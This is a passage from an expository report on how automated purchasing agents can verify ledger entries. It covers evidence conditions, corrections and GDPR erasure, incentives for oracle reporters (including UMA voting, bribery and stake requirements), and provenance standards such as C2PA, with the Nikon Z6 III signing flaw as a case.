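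The comparison with agents is imperfect. Hearsay rules mostly decide what a court may hear, and the other side can then challenge it, whereas a purchasing agent may act on an entry within seconds. The rules also fit machines awkwardly. Purdue Global Law School's *The Admissibility of Blockchain as Digital Evidence* describes a ruling that a marker placed on a satellite image by Google's computers was not hearsay, because no person had made the assertion. The marker could still be in the wrong place, and an entry that a language model wrote could likewise be wrong without being hearsay.

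### Conditions for verifying an entry

These sources, with the arithmetic of shared errors, suggest six conditions for verifying an entry about the outside world. First, the writer must have been in a position to know, as Duranti and the business-records rule both require. The Chinese rules direct judges to third parties and related data, which suggests two more conditions, a second source and evidence that somebody else can re-examine. The second source must be independent, or its errors will coincide with those of the first. Fourth, somebody else must be able and motivated to check the entry, because a reader can't count on the record-maker having the duty or interest in accuracy that Duranti wants. Fifth, the parties must agree on what the entry means, since Lemieux warns that a file can survive intact after people have lost the context they need to understand it. Sixth, there must be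 a way to correct the errors that will still get through.

Suppose Warehouse 7 meets all six conditions. A clerk counts the shelves at eight each morning, enters the figure, photographs the shelves and puts the photographs' hashes in the ledger. A delivery firm separately enters a figure from its own records of what came and went. The buyers can send an inspector, everyone defines a unit as one sealed carton, and anyone who finds an error can enter a correction that all the agents will read. Removing one condition at a time shows what each contributes:

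1. A writer with access to the event. A program now replaces the clerk and subtracts sales from last month's count. Thieves have since taken 360 cartons, which the program has no means of noticing. The photographs would still reveal the theft, but until somebody studies them the entry is only an estimate.

2. A second source that does not depend on the first. The delivery firm starts copying the clerk's figure. One morning the clerk counts and photographs the wrong bay. An inspector who goes through the photographs also finds 400 cartons, so the re-examination confirms the mistake.

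3. Evidence that another party can re-examine. There are no photographs. The clerk enters 400 and the delivery firm 40. By the time an inspector arrives, lorries have come and gone, and a fresh count can't show what was there at eight. The agents can only decide whom to believe.

4. Somebody able and motivated to check. An inspection costs $50. The entry has a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case each of the three buyers would lose $600. An inspection is then worth $30 to each buyer, so none of them pays for one, although it would be worth $90 to the three together.

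5. Agreed meaning. The clerk counts cartons and the delivery firm counts pallets of ten. Their entries read 400 and 40, both are right, and the agents call off a sound purchase. Lemieux mentions a remedy, which is to include in each entry a reference to a published vocabulary, with its version number, before hashing it.

6. A way to correct errors. At noon the inspector finds 40 cartons but has no right to write to the ledger. At one o'clock a fourth agent reads "400 units" and places an order.

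Some facts need fewer than six conditions. An agent that can rerun a calculation doesn't need a trustworthy writer, and a small purchase, such as a box of screws, doesn't justify the expense of meeting all six. Meeting all six doesn't guarantee that a record is true, because the clerk and the delivery firm could conspire and fake the photographs, but it does give an honest party a fair chance of finding out.

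### Correcting what nobody can change

In an append-only ledger, a correction is another entry. A superseding entry gives a new value, such as "E1 was wrong; Warehouse 7 held 40 units at 8:00." A revocation withdraws an entry without replacing it, which suits a clerk who knows only that the scanner was broken. A writer can also set an expiry time, so that E1 lapses at noon unless somebody renews it. Expiry works even if nobody notices a problem, but it gives no protection before noon.

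An agent that never looks for later entries will miss a correction. The inclusion proof for E1 still succeeds after the correction, because E1 is still in the tree. To learn whether E1 has been superseded, an agent has to read every later entry or consult an index of current entries that comes with its own proofs. The parties also need a rule about who may supersede which entries. A dishonest warehouse will leave its false figure in place if only the original writer can supersede it, but if anyone can, a competitor could set the warehouse's recorded stock to zero with one entry.

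A wrong entry is also harder to correct once later entries point to it. Lemieux gives the example of a land title with the owner's name misspelled. The registry can correct it by transferring the property from the misspelled name to the right one. But if the owner has meanwhile bought a car with the property as collateral, the loan record contains the hash of the faulty title, and correcting the title could invalidate that record.

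By noon, agents A, B and C have between them reserved all 400 units at Warehouse 7. If each reservation includes the hash of E1, a program can find all three and warn their owners at once. The reservations remain in force, so the warehouse has promised 400 units but has only 40. Whether A gets all 40 because it reserved first depends on the contract. A correction can't recall a lorry that has already left or reverse a payment that a smart contract released at 8:05.

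### When the law requires erasure

In European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have false data about them corrected and, in many situations, to have data about them erased. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that technical impossibility does not excuse a failure to comply. Its report on the public consultation (EDPB, 2026) lists the view that immutability overrides the GDPR among the main misinterpretations. People also keep the right to contest certain automated decisions after a smart contract has carried them out, whatever the blockchain records.

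The usual solution is to keep personal data off the ledger. Suppose the warehouse wants to record which clerk made the count. It stores the name in its own database and writes only H(*s* || name) to the ledger, where *s* is a long random number, called a salt, that it keeps secret. A hash of the name alone would not hide it, because anyone could hash every name on the staff list and look for a match. If the clerk later has a right to erasure, the warehouse deletes the name and the salt. The hash stays, so the tree and its proofs still work, but nobody can connect the hash with the clerk unless the salt has leaked or somebody breaks the hash function.

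The guidelines are not wholly clear about how far this is enough. They describe the salted hash as a possible measure, but elsewhere advise against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain at all. They are more favourable to cryptographic commitments, which also fix a value without revealing it. With the right kind of commitment, nobody can recover the value once the secret that opens it is gone, however much code-breaking improves. The EDPB warns that if a designer made no such provision, compliance may require deleting the whole blockchain. A later entry satisfies the right to rectification in some cases, but others require erasure. In *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the law firm Slaughter and May complains that the EDPB does not work through what this means in practice.

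Erasure can also remove information that agents need to verify an entry. Once the clerk's name is gone, the agents can still show that E1 is unchanged, but they can no longer show who made the count or whether that person had been near the shelves. If the warehouse has to delete the photographs because they show workers' faces, that evidence is lost too. The EDPB concludes that firms should take the utmost care over accuracy before they write anything to a blockchain.

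### Whether a history of corrections is useful

A defender of append-only ledgers can reply that old errors are worth keeping. Suppose the warehouse's stock system has written 1,000 morning counts and later entries have corrected 50 of them. A buyer can estimate the error rate at 5%, a figure that was only assumed in the earlier calculation of agent A's confidence. An ordinary database that overwrites mistakes would show 1,000 correct counts. The history also shows what each agent could have known when it acted, so A's owner need not blame A for relying at nine o'clock on a figure that nobody corrected until noon.

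This is an advantage, but the estimate covers only the errors that somebody found. If inspectors found all 50 errors during visits on 200 randomly chosen mornings, the true rate is nearer 25%. A warehouse that nobody inspects and that never corrects itself will have no recorded errors. Agents that choose suppliers by counting corrections would therefore favour warehouses that don't report their mistakes.

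## Theory: paying and punishing reporters so that they tell the truth

An entry can be verified only if somebody is able and motivated to check it. Money can provide the motive. The buyers at Warehouse 7 could pay reporters for true counts and require a deposit that they lose if a count is false, but somebody would still have to decide which counts were false.

Blockchains also need paid reporters for a technical reason. Every node runs each smart contract itself, and all the nodes must get the same result to agree on who owns what. Suppose a contract converts a price from euros to dollars at the current rate. If it looked up the rate on a website, a node in Tokyo might read $1.17 and a node in Berlin, two seconds later, $1.18. A node that joined next year and replayed the history would read yet another rate. Smart contracts can therefore use only what is already on the ledger. Somebody has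 to write the rate there, and the contract will act on it even if it is wrong, a difficulty known as the oracle problem.

Much of the evidence comes from prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay $1 if a certain event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so large sums depend on one reported fact. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) reviewed over a hundred projects for blockchain prediction markets and sorted them by how they settle on an outcome. A market about something already recorded on the blockchain needs no oracle, but the rest need a trusted arbiter, a network of reporters or a vote.

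### Medians and averages

When the fact is a number, several reporters can each submit a figure, and the contract can take the median, the middle figure in sorted order. Suppose seven reporters count the units at Warehouse 7. Four honest ones report 398, 400, 401 and 402, and three liars report 4,000. The median is 402, while the mean would be 1,943. As long as fewer than half of the reporters lie, the median can't fall outside the range of the honest reports. The liars still have some influence, since the median of the honest reports alone would have been 400.5. A fourth liar would let them set the figure to whatever they wanted.

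A median doesn't help if the reporters accurately report a price that somebody has rigged. Polymarket, a large prediction market, offers bets on whether the price of Bitcoin will rise over the next five minutes, and settles them by the price at the end. A trader with a large bet can buy or sell Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price to the winning side. Researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University examined about 16,000 of these contracts over two months and found repeated bursts of such trading just before settlement. According to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026), they estimated that this trading moved about $1.28 million, or some $80 per contract, from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders.

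A time-weighted average makes this more expensive. If the price was *p*ᵢ for Δ*t*ᵢ seconds, the average over a window of *T* seconds is

(*p*₁Δ*t*₁ + *p*₂Δ*t*₂ + …) / *T*.

Suppose Bitcoin trades at $100,000 for 295 seconds and a trader then holds it at $101,000 for the last five. The closing price is $1,000 too high, but the five-minute average is only about $17 too high. To raise the average by $1,000, the trader would have to keep the price $1,000 higher for the whole five minutes, or $60,000 higher for five seconds. But the average is also slow to reflect real changes. If the price really falls to $90,000 a minute before the end and stays there, the average is still $98,000. A trader with enough at stake may also pay to move the average.

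### When a majority is better than one reporter

A contract can settle a question such as "Have the machines arrived?" by taking the reporters' majority answer. Suppose three independent reporters are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which gives a total probability of 89.6%. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, generalises this result. If reporters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a larger majority vote is more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of reporters grows. If each is right less than half the time, adding reporters makes the majority less accurate. For example, three reporters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

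Independence matters as much as numbers. Suppose that half the time all the reporters copy one website, which is itself right 80% of the time, and otherwise they investigate separately. Each reporter is still right 80% of the time, but the majority gains much less:

| Reporters | Always independent | Copy one source half the time | Always copy one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
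| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.1% | 80% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 89.4% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% | 80% |

Eleven reporters who copy half the time are slightly less accurate than three who never copy, and their accuracy cannot exceed 90% however many of them there are.

Reporters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if some questions are harder than others. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Chainlink put 1,660 Polymarket questions to language models. The answers were right 89.3% of the time overall, but 99.7% on sports and 84.3% on politics. If the models' errors were independent, a majority of three such models would be right about 97% of the time. Since the errors cluster in politics, the gain from taking a majority would probably be smaller.

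### A claim that stands unless somebody objects

Asking many reporters about every event is wasteful when the answer is usually obvious. An optimistic oracle accepts one person's claim unless somebody challenges it in time. Sui's *Resolution Patterns*, a programmers' guide for the Sui blockchain, describes this as the established design for outcomes that no price feed reports, such as who won a match. The best-known example is run by UMA, a project that Polymarket uses to settle its markets. Polymarket's *Resolution* gives the steps:

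1. A proposer names the outcome and deposits a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anybody may dispute the claim by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the claim stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. After a dispute, a second round begins with a new proposal.
4. If somebody disputes that one too, the question goes to the holders of UMA's token. They debate the evidence for a day or two and then vote for about 48 hours.

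The winner of a dispute recovers their own bond and gets half of the loser's. In August 2025, UMA limited proposals on Polymarket to a list of approved addresses, 37 at first, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. The list included employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, and users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes other powers administrators have over individual questions, including control of the bond size and the time allowed for a challenge.

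To vote, token holders must first stake their tokens, and each vote counts in proportion to the stake. For the first 24 hours, voters submit only a salted hash of their answer, so nobody can copy another's vote. In the next 24 hours, they reveal the answer and the salt. Under UMA's *DVM 2.0*, voters must cast at least 5 million tokens, and 65% of all staked tokens must back the same answer, or the vote rolls over to another round. UMA's *UMIP173 -Approve DVM Upgrade to DVM 2.0* introduced rewards for staking and penalties for voting wrongly or failing to vote. It also let administrators' emergency proposals bypass the vote.

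The arrangement depends on people voluntarily checking claims. A successful challenger gains $375 and an unsuccessful one loses $750, so a challenge pays only if the challenger is more than two-thirds sure of winning. If 1% of proposals are false, somebody who checks every proposal earns at most $3.75 per check on average, while twenty minutes of work at $12 an hour costs $4. The fewer false proposals there are, the less a checker earns. On Polymarket, people who would lose their bets because of a false proposal have a much stronger motive to check than the bond provides. But a false entry about Warehouse 7 may not hurt anybody who can see the shelves.

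### Voting for the expected answer

Condorcet's calculation assumes that reporters give the answer they believe. UMA's voters have a different incentive, because UMA counts a vote as wrong if it disagrees with the result. Suppose a voter wins $10 for siding with the result and loses $20 otherwise, and expects the true answer to win with probability *q*. Voting for the truth is worth 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*) on average, and voting for the false answer is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q*. The first is larger exactly when *q* is more than one half. That threshold is the same for any reward and penalty, so raising the penalty gives voters a stronger reason to predict one another correctly but doesn't lower the threshold.

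Usually they predict that the others will tell the truth. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't communicate often coordinate on an answer that stands out, such as the station clock when two strangers have to meet in a city. Such an answer is called a Schelling point, and UMA calls its vote a Schelling point mechanism. The true answer stands out because everybody can look it up separately, while there are many possible lies. But if voters come to expect a false answer to win, each does best by voting for it, even if they all know the truth. Rahman and colleagues warn that voters may be afraid to vote truthfully when large holders have visibly backed the wrong answer, and cite Polymarket's March 2025 market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States.

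A briber can exploit this cheaply. Suppose the machines have not arrived, and the supplier promises $31 to every voter who votes "arrived" and is outvoted. If "not arrived" wins, a dishonest voter loses $20 but collects the bribe, for a net gain of $11, while an honest voter gains $10. If "arrived" wins, the dishonest voter gains $10 and the honest one loses $20. Voting dishonestly pays more in both cases. If all the voters follow this reasoning, "arrived" wins and the supplier owes nothing. The supplier must make the promise credible, for example by locking $31 per voter in a smart contract.

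Hidden ballots are a weaker defence against bribery than their supporters suggest. Asianet Newsable's *How UMA Turns Game Theory Into Data Integrity* (2025) reports the argument that a briber can't check how someone voted if nobody can see the votes. But UMA makes the votes public in the second phase, and a contract could pay the bribes then. A voter could also prove their vote earlier by showing the briber the salt. Hiding the ballots does stop voters from copying a large token holder's vote as it comes in, but they may still believe what that holder announces.

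Rahman and colleagues favour panels of voters chosen at random, so that an attacker can't know in advance whom to corrupt, with a larger panel and higher bonds at each appeal. They also mention schemes with mathematical guarantees of truthful answers. Nobody has used these in practice, partly because they are complex, vulnerable to people with many false identities, and liable to fail when voters rely on the same source.

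### Who holds the votes

When votes are weighted by stake, the result may reflect far fewer judgements than there are voters. If one person held more than 65% of the staked tokens, the result would be as accurate as that person's vote, however many others voted.

Rahman and colleagues report, in a paper first posted in October 2025 and since revised, that the five largest UMA wallets account for 45.6% of votes and the largest 13 for more than 65%. Those 13 wallets could therefore pass any result by voting together. The largest five could block any result, because blocking takes only a little over 35%. One person may own several wallets, so the number of people involved could be even smaller.

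Two newspaper investigations in May 2026 found that a few wallets held much of the voting power in Polymarket disputes. Bloomberg analysed more than 6,400 addresses that had voted over three years and found that nine wallets held half of the voting power, according to BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*. Osipovich and Kessler (2026) reported on the voters for the Wall Street Journal in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*. According to Finance Magnates' summary of the Journal's findings, *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, the ten largest wallets had more than half of the voting power in most disputes, and at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer.

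### How much stake a vote needs

If some voters will lie when it pays, the designer has to make sure that it doesn't. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, a paper from November 2026, state the condition precisely. Let *W* be the value of all the stake committed to a vote, *α* the share of it that decides the result, and *π* the most that anybody could gain from a false result. Lying doesn't pay if

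*αW* ≥ *π*, or equivalently *W* ≥ *π*/*α*.

Suppose a smart contract will pay the supplier $650,000 once voters confirm that the machines have reached Warehouse 7. With *α* = 0.65, the vote needs $1 million of stake. If voters have committed tokens worth $1.2 million, those who force through a false result risk $780,000 to gain $650,000, so they lose $130,000 if they forfeit their stake. If the token's price falls by a quarter before the vote and nobody withdraws any tokens, the total stake is worth $900,000 and controlling the result puts only $585,000 at risk. The fraud then makes a profit of $65,000 even if those who commit it forfeit their stake.

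The condition also fails if the same stake backs too many contracts at once. Suppose voters with a combined stake of $1 million back three contracts, and a false result on any one of them would bring in $390,000. Each contract is safe by itself, because controlling its vote means risking $650,000. But three false results would bring in $1.17 million, and the voters can't lose more than their $1 million.

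All of this assumes that a lying majority forfeits its stake. Under UMA's rules, the majority keeps its stake and the honest minority is penalized, because the vote defines the right answer. An old version of UMA's documentation described a different guarantee, that buying 51% of the tokens would always cost more than an attacker could gain. The system could maintain this by charging fees and using them to buy tokens, which would raise the price. But the attacker would still own the tokens after the vote, so the purchase price isn't the cost of the fraud.

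### A second tier of review

Liu and colleagues propose a protocol in which a trusted reviewer can punish the majority. When someone challenges a claim on a prediction market, the protocol estimates *π* from the total value of the bets still open and calculates the stake required. It then announces a reward, and the vote goes ahead only if voters commit enough stake. The result takes effect at once, but the winning voters' stake stays locked for a further period, during which anybody can deposit a bond and appeal to the reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the result was wrong, it still stands, but the voters who supported it forfeit their stake, which goes towards compensating the people who lost money.

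To deal with stake that backs several contracts, the protocol divides each contract's required stake among its voters in proportion to what they committed. If voter *i* has committed *w*ᵢⱼ to contract *j*, which needs *r*ⱼ = *π*ⱼ/*α*ⱼ and has *W*ⱼ in total, the voter's share is *r*ⱼ*w*ᵢⱼ/*W*ⱼ. The votes go ahead only if

- every contract has enough stake, so that *W*ⱼ ≥ *r*ⱼ, and
- no voter's shares add up to more than that voter's whole stake.

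Liu and colleagues prove that, under these two conditions, no group of voters can profit by falsifying any combination of results. They divide the gain from each false result among the voters who supported it, in proportion to the stake each used. The first condition ensures that no voter's share of the gains exceeds the stake that voter used in the attack, and the second ensures that it doesn't exceed the voter's whole stake. Each voter therefore forfeits at least as much as their share, so the group can't make a net gain.

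In the example with three contracts, each needs $600,000 of stake, so the protocol would let only one go ahead on $1 million. Even two would be unsafe, because if all the stake backed both, voters with $650,000 of it could falsify both results and gain $780,000.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Liu and colleagues assume that somebody appeals against every manipulated result, that the reviewer always judges correctly, and that each question has one right answer that voters can find from public evidence. They exclude ambiguous questions, such as whether a politician's jacket counted as a suit. The protocol therefore moves the problem of trust to the reviewer. This is still useful because hearing only appeals is much less work than settling every dispute. Many disputes are also routine. In 54% of 3,323 past votes, UMA's voters decided only that the proposal had come too early.

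### What it costs to get enough voters

Voters also need to be paid enough to take part. Liu and colleagues propose paying each contract's voters a fixed sum, split in proportion to stake. Suppose a vote needs $10 of stake. One possible voter has $100 to stake and would spend 90 cents on checking, and another has $1,000 and would spend $5. A fixed rate per dollar of stake would have to reach half a cent to attract either voter, and at that rate the larger one would take part and be paid $5. A shared pool of $1 would attract only the smaller voter, whose stake is enough for the vote. The larger voter's share of the pool wouldn't cover the $5 it would spend on checking.

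Finding out whether a given pool can attract enough voters is computationally hard in general, even for one contract, so the protocol uses a shortcut. It lists voters by their checking cost per dollar of stake, lowest first, and adds each one who would still profit from joining. Liu and colleagues prove that nobody then wants to leave or join, and that a large enough pool always attracts the required stake if that much stake exists.

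They tested the idea in a simulation based on 3,029 Polymarket markets that people had challenged before June 2026, using the real stakes of UMA's voters at the time. They had to invent the costs of checking, so they tried averages of $0.20, $1 and $4 per voter. Of the markets that could go ahead, 99% needed rewards of no more than about $20, $120 and $480 respectively. One forfeited $750 bond would cover any of these. When the simulation handled markets in batches using a more cautious method, the 99th-percentile reward in the most expensive scenario rose to about $4,000, though 95% of batches still needed less than $500.

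The rewards are low partly because the method often needs only one or a few large voters. This is safe in the model, where anyone who checks learns the right answer. But real voters make honest mistakes, and relying on a single large voter loses the accuracy that a majority would have under Condorcet's theorem. The reviewer would have to catch those mistakes too, after the money had been paid out.

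The simulation also revealed a weakness in UMA. In 24 of the markets, the total available stake was too small to meet the condition. The estimate may exaggerate the danger, since it treats the full value of the open bets as the attacker's gain, and one attacker would rarely hold all the bets on the losing side. But it could also understate the danger, because it counts every token that voters had staked, including those of people who might not have voted.

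### Whether a lie would destroy the liars' own tokens

UMA's defenders reply that if voters approved a plainly false result, people would stop trusting the oracle, the token would lose its value, and the voters who hold it would be the first to lose money. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Polymarket and UMA are Building Prediction Markets Oracle with EigenLayer*, UMA holds that the value of a voting token "should be linked to the correct function of the oracle". Concentrated ownership can strengthen this deterrent. A holder with $5 million in tokens loses $500,000 if the price falls by 10%, and would need a very large bet to make up for that.

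But the loss has no fixed relation to the gain, as Liu and colleagues object, and none of it compensates the victims. The voters who controlled the result with $780,000 of tokens gained $650,000, so they lose money overall only if the token falls by more than 83%. A fall of 10% costs them $78,000, and if they had borrowed the tokens, the lender would bear that loss. Rahman and colleagues add that when the price falls, the next attack becomes cheaper. The price can also fall for reasons unrelated to fraud. Liu and colleagues found that the dollar value of UMA's voting stake declined after 2025, and that on some past dates it would have been too small to secure a $5 million market.

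The argument is strongest for small frauds by large holders who expect to keep their tokens, and weakest for a single large fraud. It also depends on people finding out that the result was false. If voters wrongly confirm that machines have arrived at Warehouse 7, the buyer may discover the empty bay, but outsiders would have only the buyer's word against the supplier's. Unless somebody had kept evidence of what was in the bay, the token's price might not fall, and a reviewer could not reliably punish the lie.

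## Provenance standards: what a signed history of data certifies

A photograph of the empty bay would help the reviewer, provided that the reviewer could find out which camera took it and whether anybody has altered it since. This recorded history is the photograph's provenance. Several groups have published standard formats for provenance, most of which use digital signatures:

| Standard | Who signs | What they sign | What a valid signature leaves open |
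|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA Content Credentials, for media | A camera, editing program or image generator, for the owner of a key | Statements about how a file came about, with a hash of the file | Whether the picture shows what it appears to show |
| W3C PROV, for any data | Nobody, unless the user adds a signature | A description of what produced what, and who was responsible | Whether the description is accurate |
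| W3C Verifiable Credentials, for people, firms and things | An issuer, such as a licensing body | Claims about somebody or something | Whether the claims are true |
| in-toto, for software | Whoever carries out each step of production | Hashes of the files that went in and came out | What happened during the step |
| SLSA, for software | Usually the service that builds the software | Which source code and process produced a package | Whether the code is safe |
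| SCITT, for products of any kind | An issuer signs a statement, and a log operator signs a receipt | The statement, and its place in the log | Whether the statement is true |

### One photograph, from the camera to the reader

Content Credentials come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera to support them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Canon (2026) has since announced a system for news organisations that issues certificates to two of its camera models and adds trusted time-stamps.

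Suppose an inspector photographs the bay at Warehouse 7 with such a camera. The camera adds a manifest to the image file. In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) divides a manifest into three parts:

1. The assertions are separate statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the location and the fact that the camera created the file.
2. The claim lists the assertions and ties them to a signer.
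3. The claim signature covers the claim. The camera makes it with a private key.

One required assertion contains a hash of the image file. The hash excludes the manifest, because the manifest is stored in the file and writing the hash there changes the file. The camera reserves blank space for the manifest, hashes the rest of the file, and then fills in the hash and the signature. A reader's program repeats the calculation, again leaving out the manifest. If somebody has painted cartons into the empty bay, the two hashes differ.

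The program must also check whose key made the signature, since a forger can create a key and sign with it. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the owners of keys, issues a certificate for the camera's key. C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it accepts and a second list for time-stamping services. A forger's signature may be mathematically correct, but it won't lead back to a listed authority. The 1F916 Protocol Project applies the same principle to agents' records. Its checking software must label a record "unanchored" if every key used in the check came with the record.

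Content Credentials show only that the provenance data are well formed and unaltered, that they belong to the file, and that the signer is on a trusted list. They do not indicate "whether a given set of provenance data is 'true'", as C2PA (2025) acknowledges in an explanatory paper. The word "authenticity" in the coalition's name can therefore mislead. The specification uses it for facts that someone can verify as untampered, which is close to Duranti's sense, but many people would take an authentic photograph to be one that shows what really happened.

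### Edits and lost manifests

Suppose a newspaper crops the inspector's photograph. The camera's hash no longer matches the picture, so the editing program adds a second manifest with a hash of the cropped version. The program also lists the original as an ingredient, checks the original's manifest and records the result. A reader who has only the cropped picture can check it against the newspaper's hash but not the camera's. The reader therefore depends on the editing program for the claim that the original matched its own manifest.

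The chain can also have gaps. If somebody edits the picture with software that doesn't support the standard, the next signer can still attach a new manifest. C2PA says readers can then base their trust in the file on that signer. This is reasonable if the signer is a newspaper that examined the picture, and less so if a program signed it automatically.

Pictures often lose their manifests. Many social media platforms discard the manifest when they resize a picture, and taking a screenshot also removes it. In its security guidance, C2PA acknowledges that it offers no protection against the complete removal of a manifest. The signer can optionally keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository. An invisible watermark in the picture, or a fingerprint computed from its visible features, then helps a reader find the copy. Unlike a hash, the fingerprint also matches near-duplicates, so C2PA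 recommends that a person check the match.

Attackers can exploit these weaker links. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites work in which attackers craft a picture that gets matched to another picture's legitimate history. Attackers can also remove a manifest and attach a new one with different assertions. The new signature may also be valid, so a reader has to check who signed as well as whether the signature is valid.

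### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released new software for its Z6 III camera, including a service that "increases the credibility of images" by signing them under the C2PA standard. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a fault that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered. The camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots, could be made to accept image data from elsewhere and sign the result.

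Horshack first obtained a signature for a picture taken with a camera that had no certificate. He then got the Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes. The signed picture was an exact copy of the generated image, not a photograph of a screen. The hash matched and the key belonged to a genuine Nikon camera, but the signature falsely implied that the camera had captured the scene.

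Nikon suspended the service and told its customers that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. It wrote that the credentials on existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their credentials, as Horshack did. The suspension didn't disable the cameras, so an owner who never connected to Nikon's online service could keep signing pictures.

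Most readers also didn't learn of the revocation, because the available checking programs didn't look up by default whether an issuer had revoked a certificate. When Horshack switched this check on, his pictures failed it, as they should have. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November 2025 and reports that months later Adobe's inspection tool still showed the signature as valid, while another certified tool showed it as invalid. Neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked.

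### Faults that better engineering could remove

The Nikon case is one example in a wider security study by Golaszewski and colleagues at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and the firm Hacker Factor. Checking programs that follow the specification are supposed to detect tampering with the credentials and changes to the file outside certain excluded parts. The researchers conclude that the specification guarantees neither, because a program can follow it and still accept signatures from a stolen key.

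C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, and it allows only one method, an online query about the individual certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that programs should instead download complete lists of revoked certificates, because this would reveal less about the reader.

They found three other faults that would matter to a buyer at Warehouse 7:

- Location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location outside the hashed part of the file, an arrangement meant to let people remove it later. Golaszewski and colleagues put in a false location, and a certified checking program displayed it without a warning. The location may be the only thing that connects a picture of bare shelves with Warehouse 7.
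- Time. The signed data contain no reference to the trusted time-stamp, so somebody can replace the stamp without invalidating the signature. A picture of the bay on Monday could then pass for one from Friday.
- Expiry. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA's answer is that a trusted time-stamp keeps a credential usable after the certificate expires, but the signer has to have added one in time.

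Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Google and C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the rest. Golaszewski and colleagues also criticise C2PA's certification of products, which relies largely on what the makers report about themselves.

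Stricter rules could fix most of these problems. They would not help if an inspector photographed the wrong bay, or if a supplier hid the machines before the inspector arrived, because the camera would correctly sign the picture in either case.

### Histories and qualifications

W3C, the web's main standards body, published PROV in 2013 as a general vocabulary for describing the provenance of data, not only media. PROV distinguishes entities, activities and agents, where an agent may be a person, an organisation or a program. In the warehouse example, the photograph is an entity, the inspection that produced it is an activity, and the inspector is the agent responsible. If a stock report draws on the photograph, a link records that the report derives from it. After an error, a program can follow these links, as it could follow the hashes in the agents' reservations. But PROV doesn't require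 a signature, so a user who wants protection against tampering has to sign the description or enter its hash in a ledger.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey informed by PROV, applies the idea to what AI agents do. It separates what influenced an action from what supports it. If agent A orders 150 units after reading the stock entry, a perfect history links the entry to the order but doesn't show that the entry justified it, since a false entry could have caused the same order. The survey finds that few of the 71 works it covers report traces protected against tampering.

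Verifiable Credentials, another W3C standard, are signed claims that a holder can show to others. Suppose a licensing body signs a claim that an inspector is qualified to inspect warehouses and gives it to the inspector, whose software shows it to agent A. Agent A checks the signature against the licensing body's public key, then checks the expiry date and any list of revoked credentials. It doesn't have to ask the licensing body about this inspector, which keeps the body from learning who is hiring whom.

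Under version 2.0, which W3C published in May 2025, verifying a credential does not include evaluating whether its claims are true. Agent A must decide for itself whether the licensing body is competent. Even if it is, the licence is evidence that the inspector knows how to count stock, not that the inspector was at Warehouse 7 this morning or counted correctly.

### Software packages

Programmers build most software from packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish. The stock system at Warehouse 7 may contain hundreds of them, and a malicious one could change the count before the system signs it. Provenance standards for software are meant to show where each package came from.

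in-toto covers the steps of production. A project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry them out. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and of those that came out. If the files that leave the build step have different hashes from those that enter the packaging step, somebody changed them in between. The hashes give no such warning about malicious code that enters during a step, because the authorised party signs the result.

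SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a build record should contain and how well the build should be protected. The service that builds a package usually signs an attestation, which identifies the package by its hash and names the source code and process that produced it. This is a good defence against someone who steals a programmer's password and uploads a package by hand. The anonymous blogger AutoDoc describes such an attack on Axios, a widely used package, in *Last week I told you to check provenance*. The malicious versions lacked the attestation that genuine releases carry, so anyone who checked for one could have caught them.

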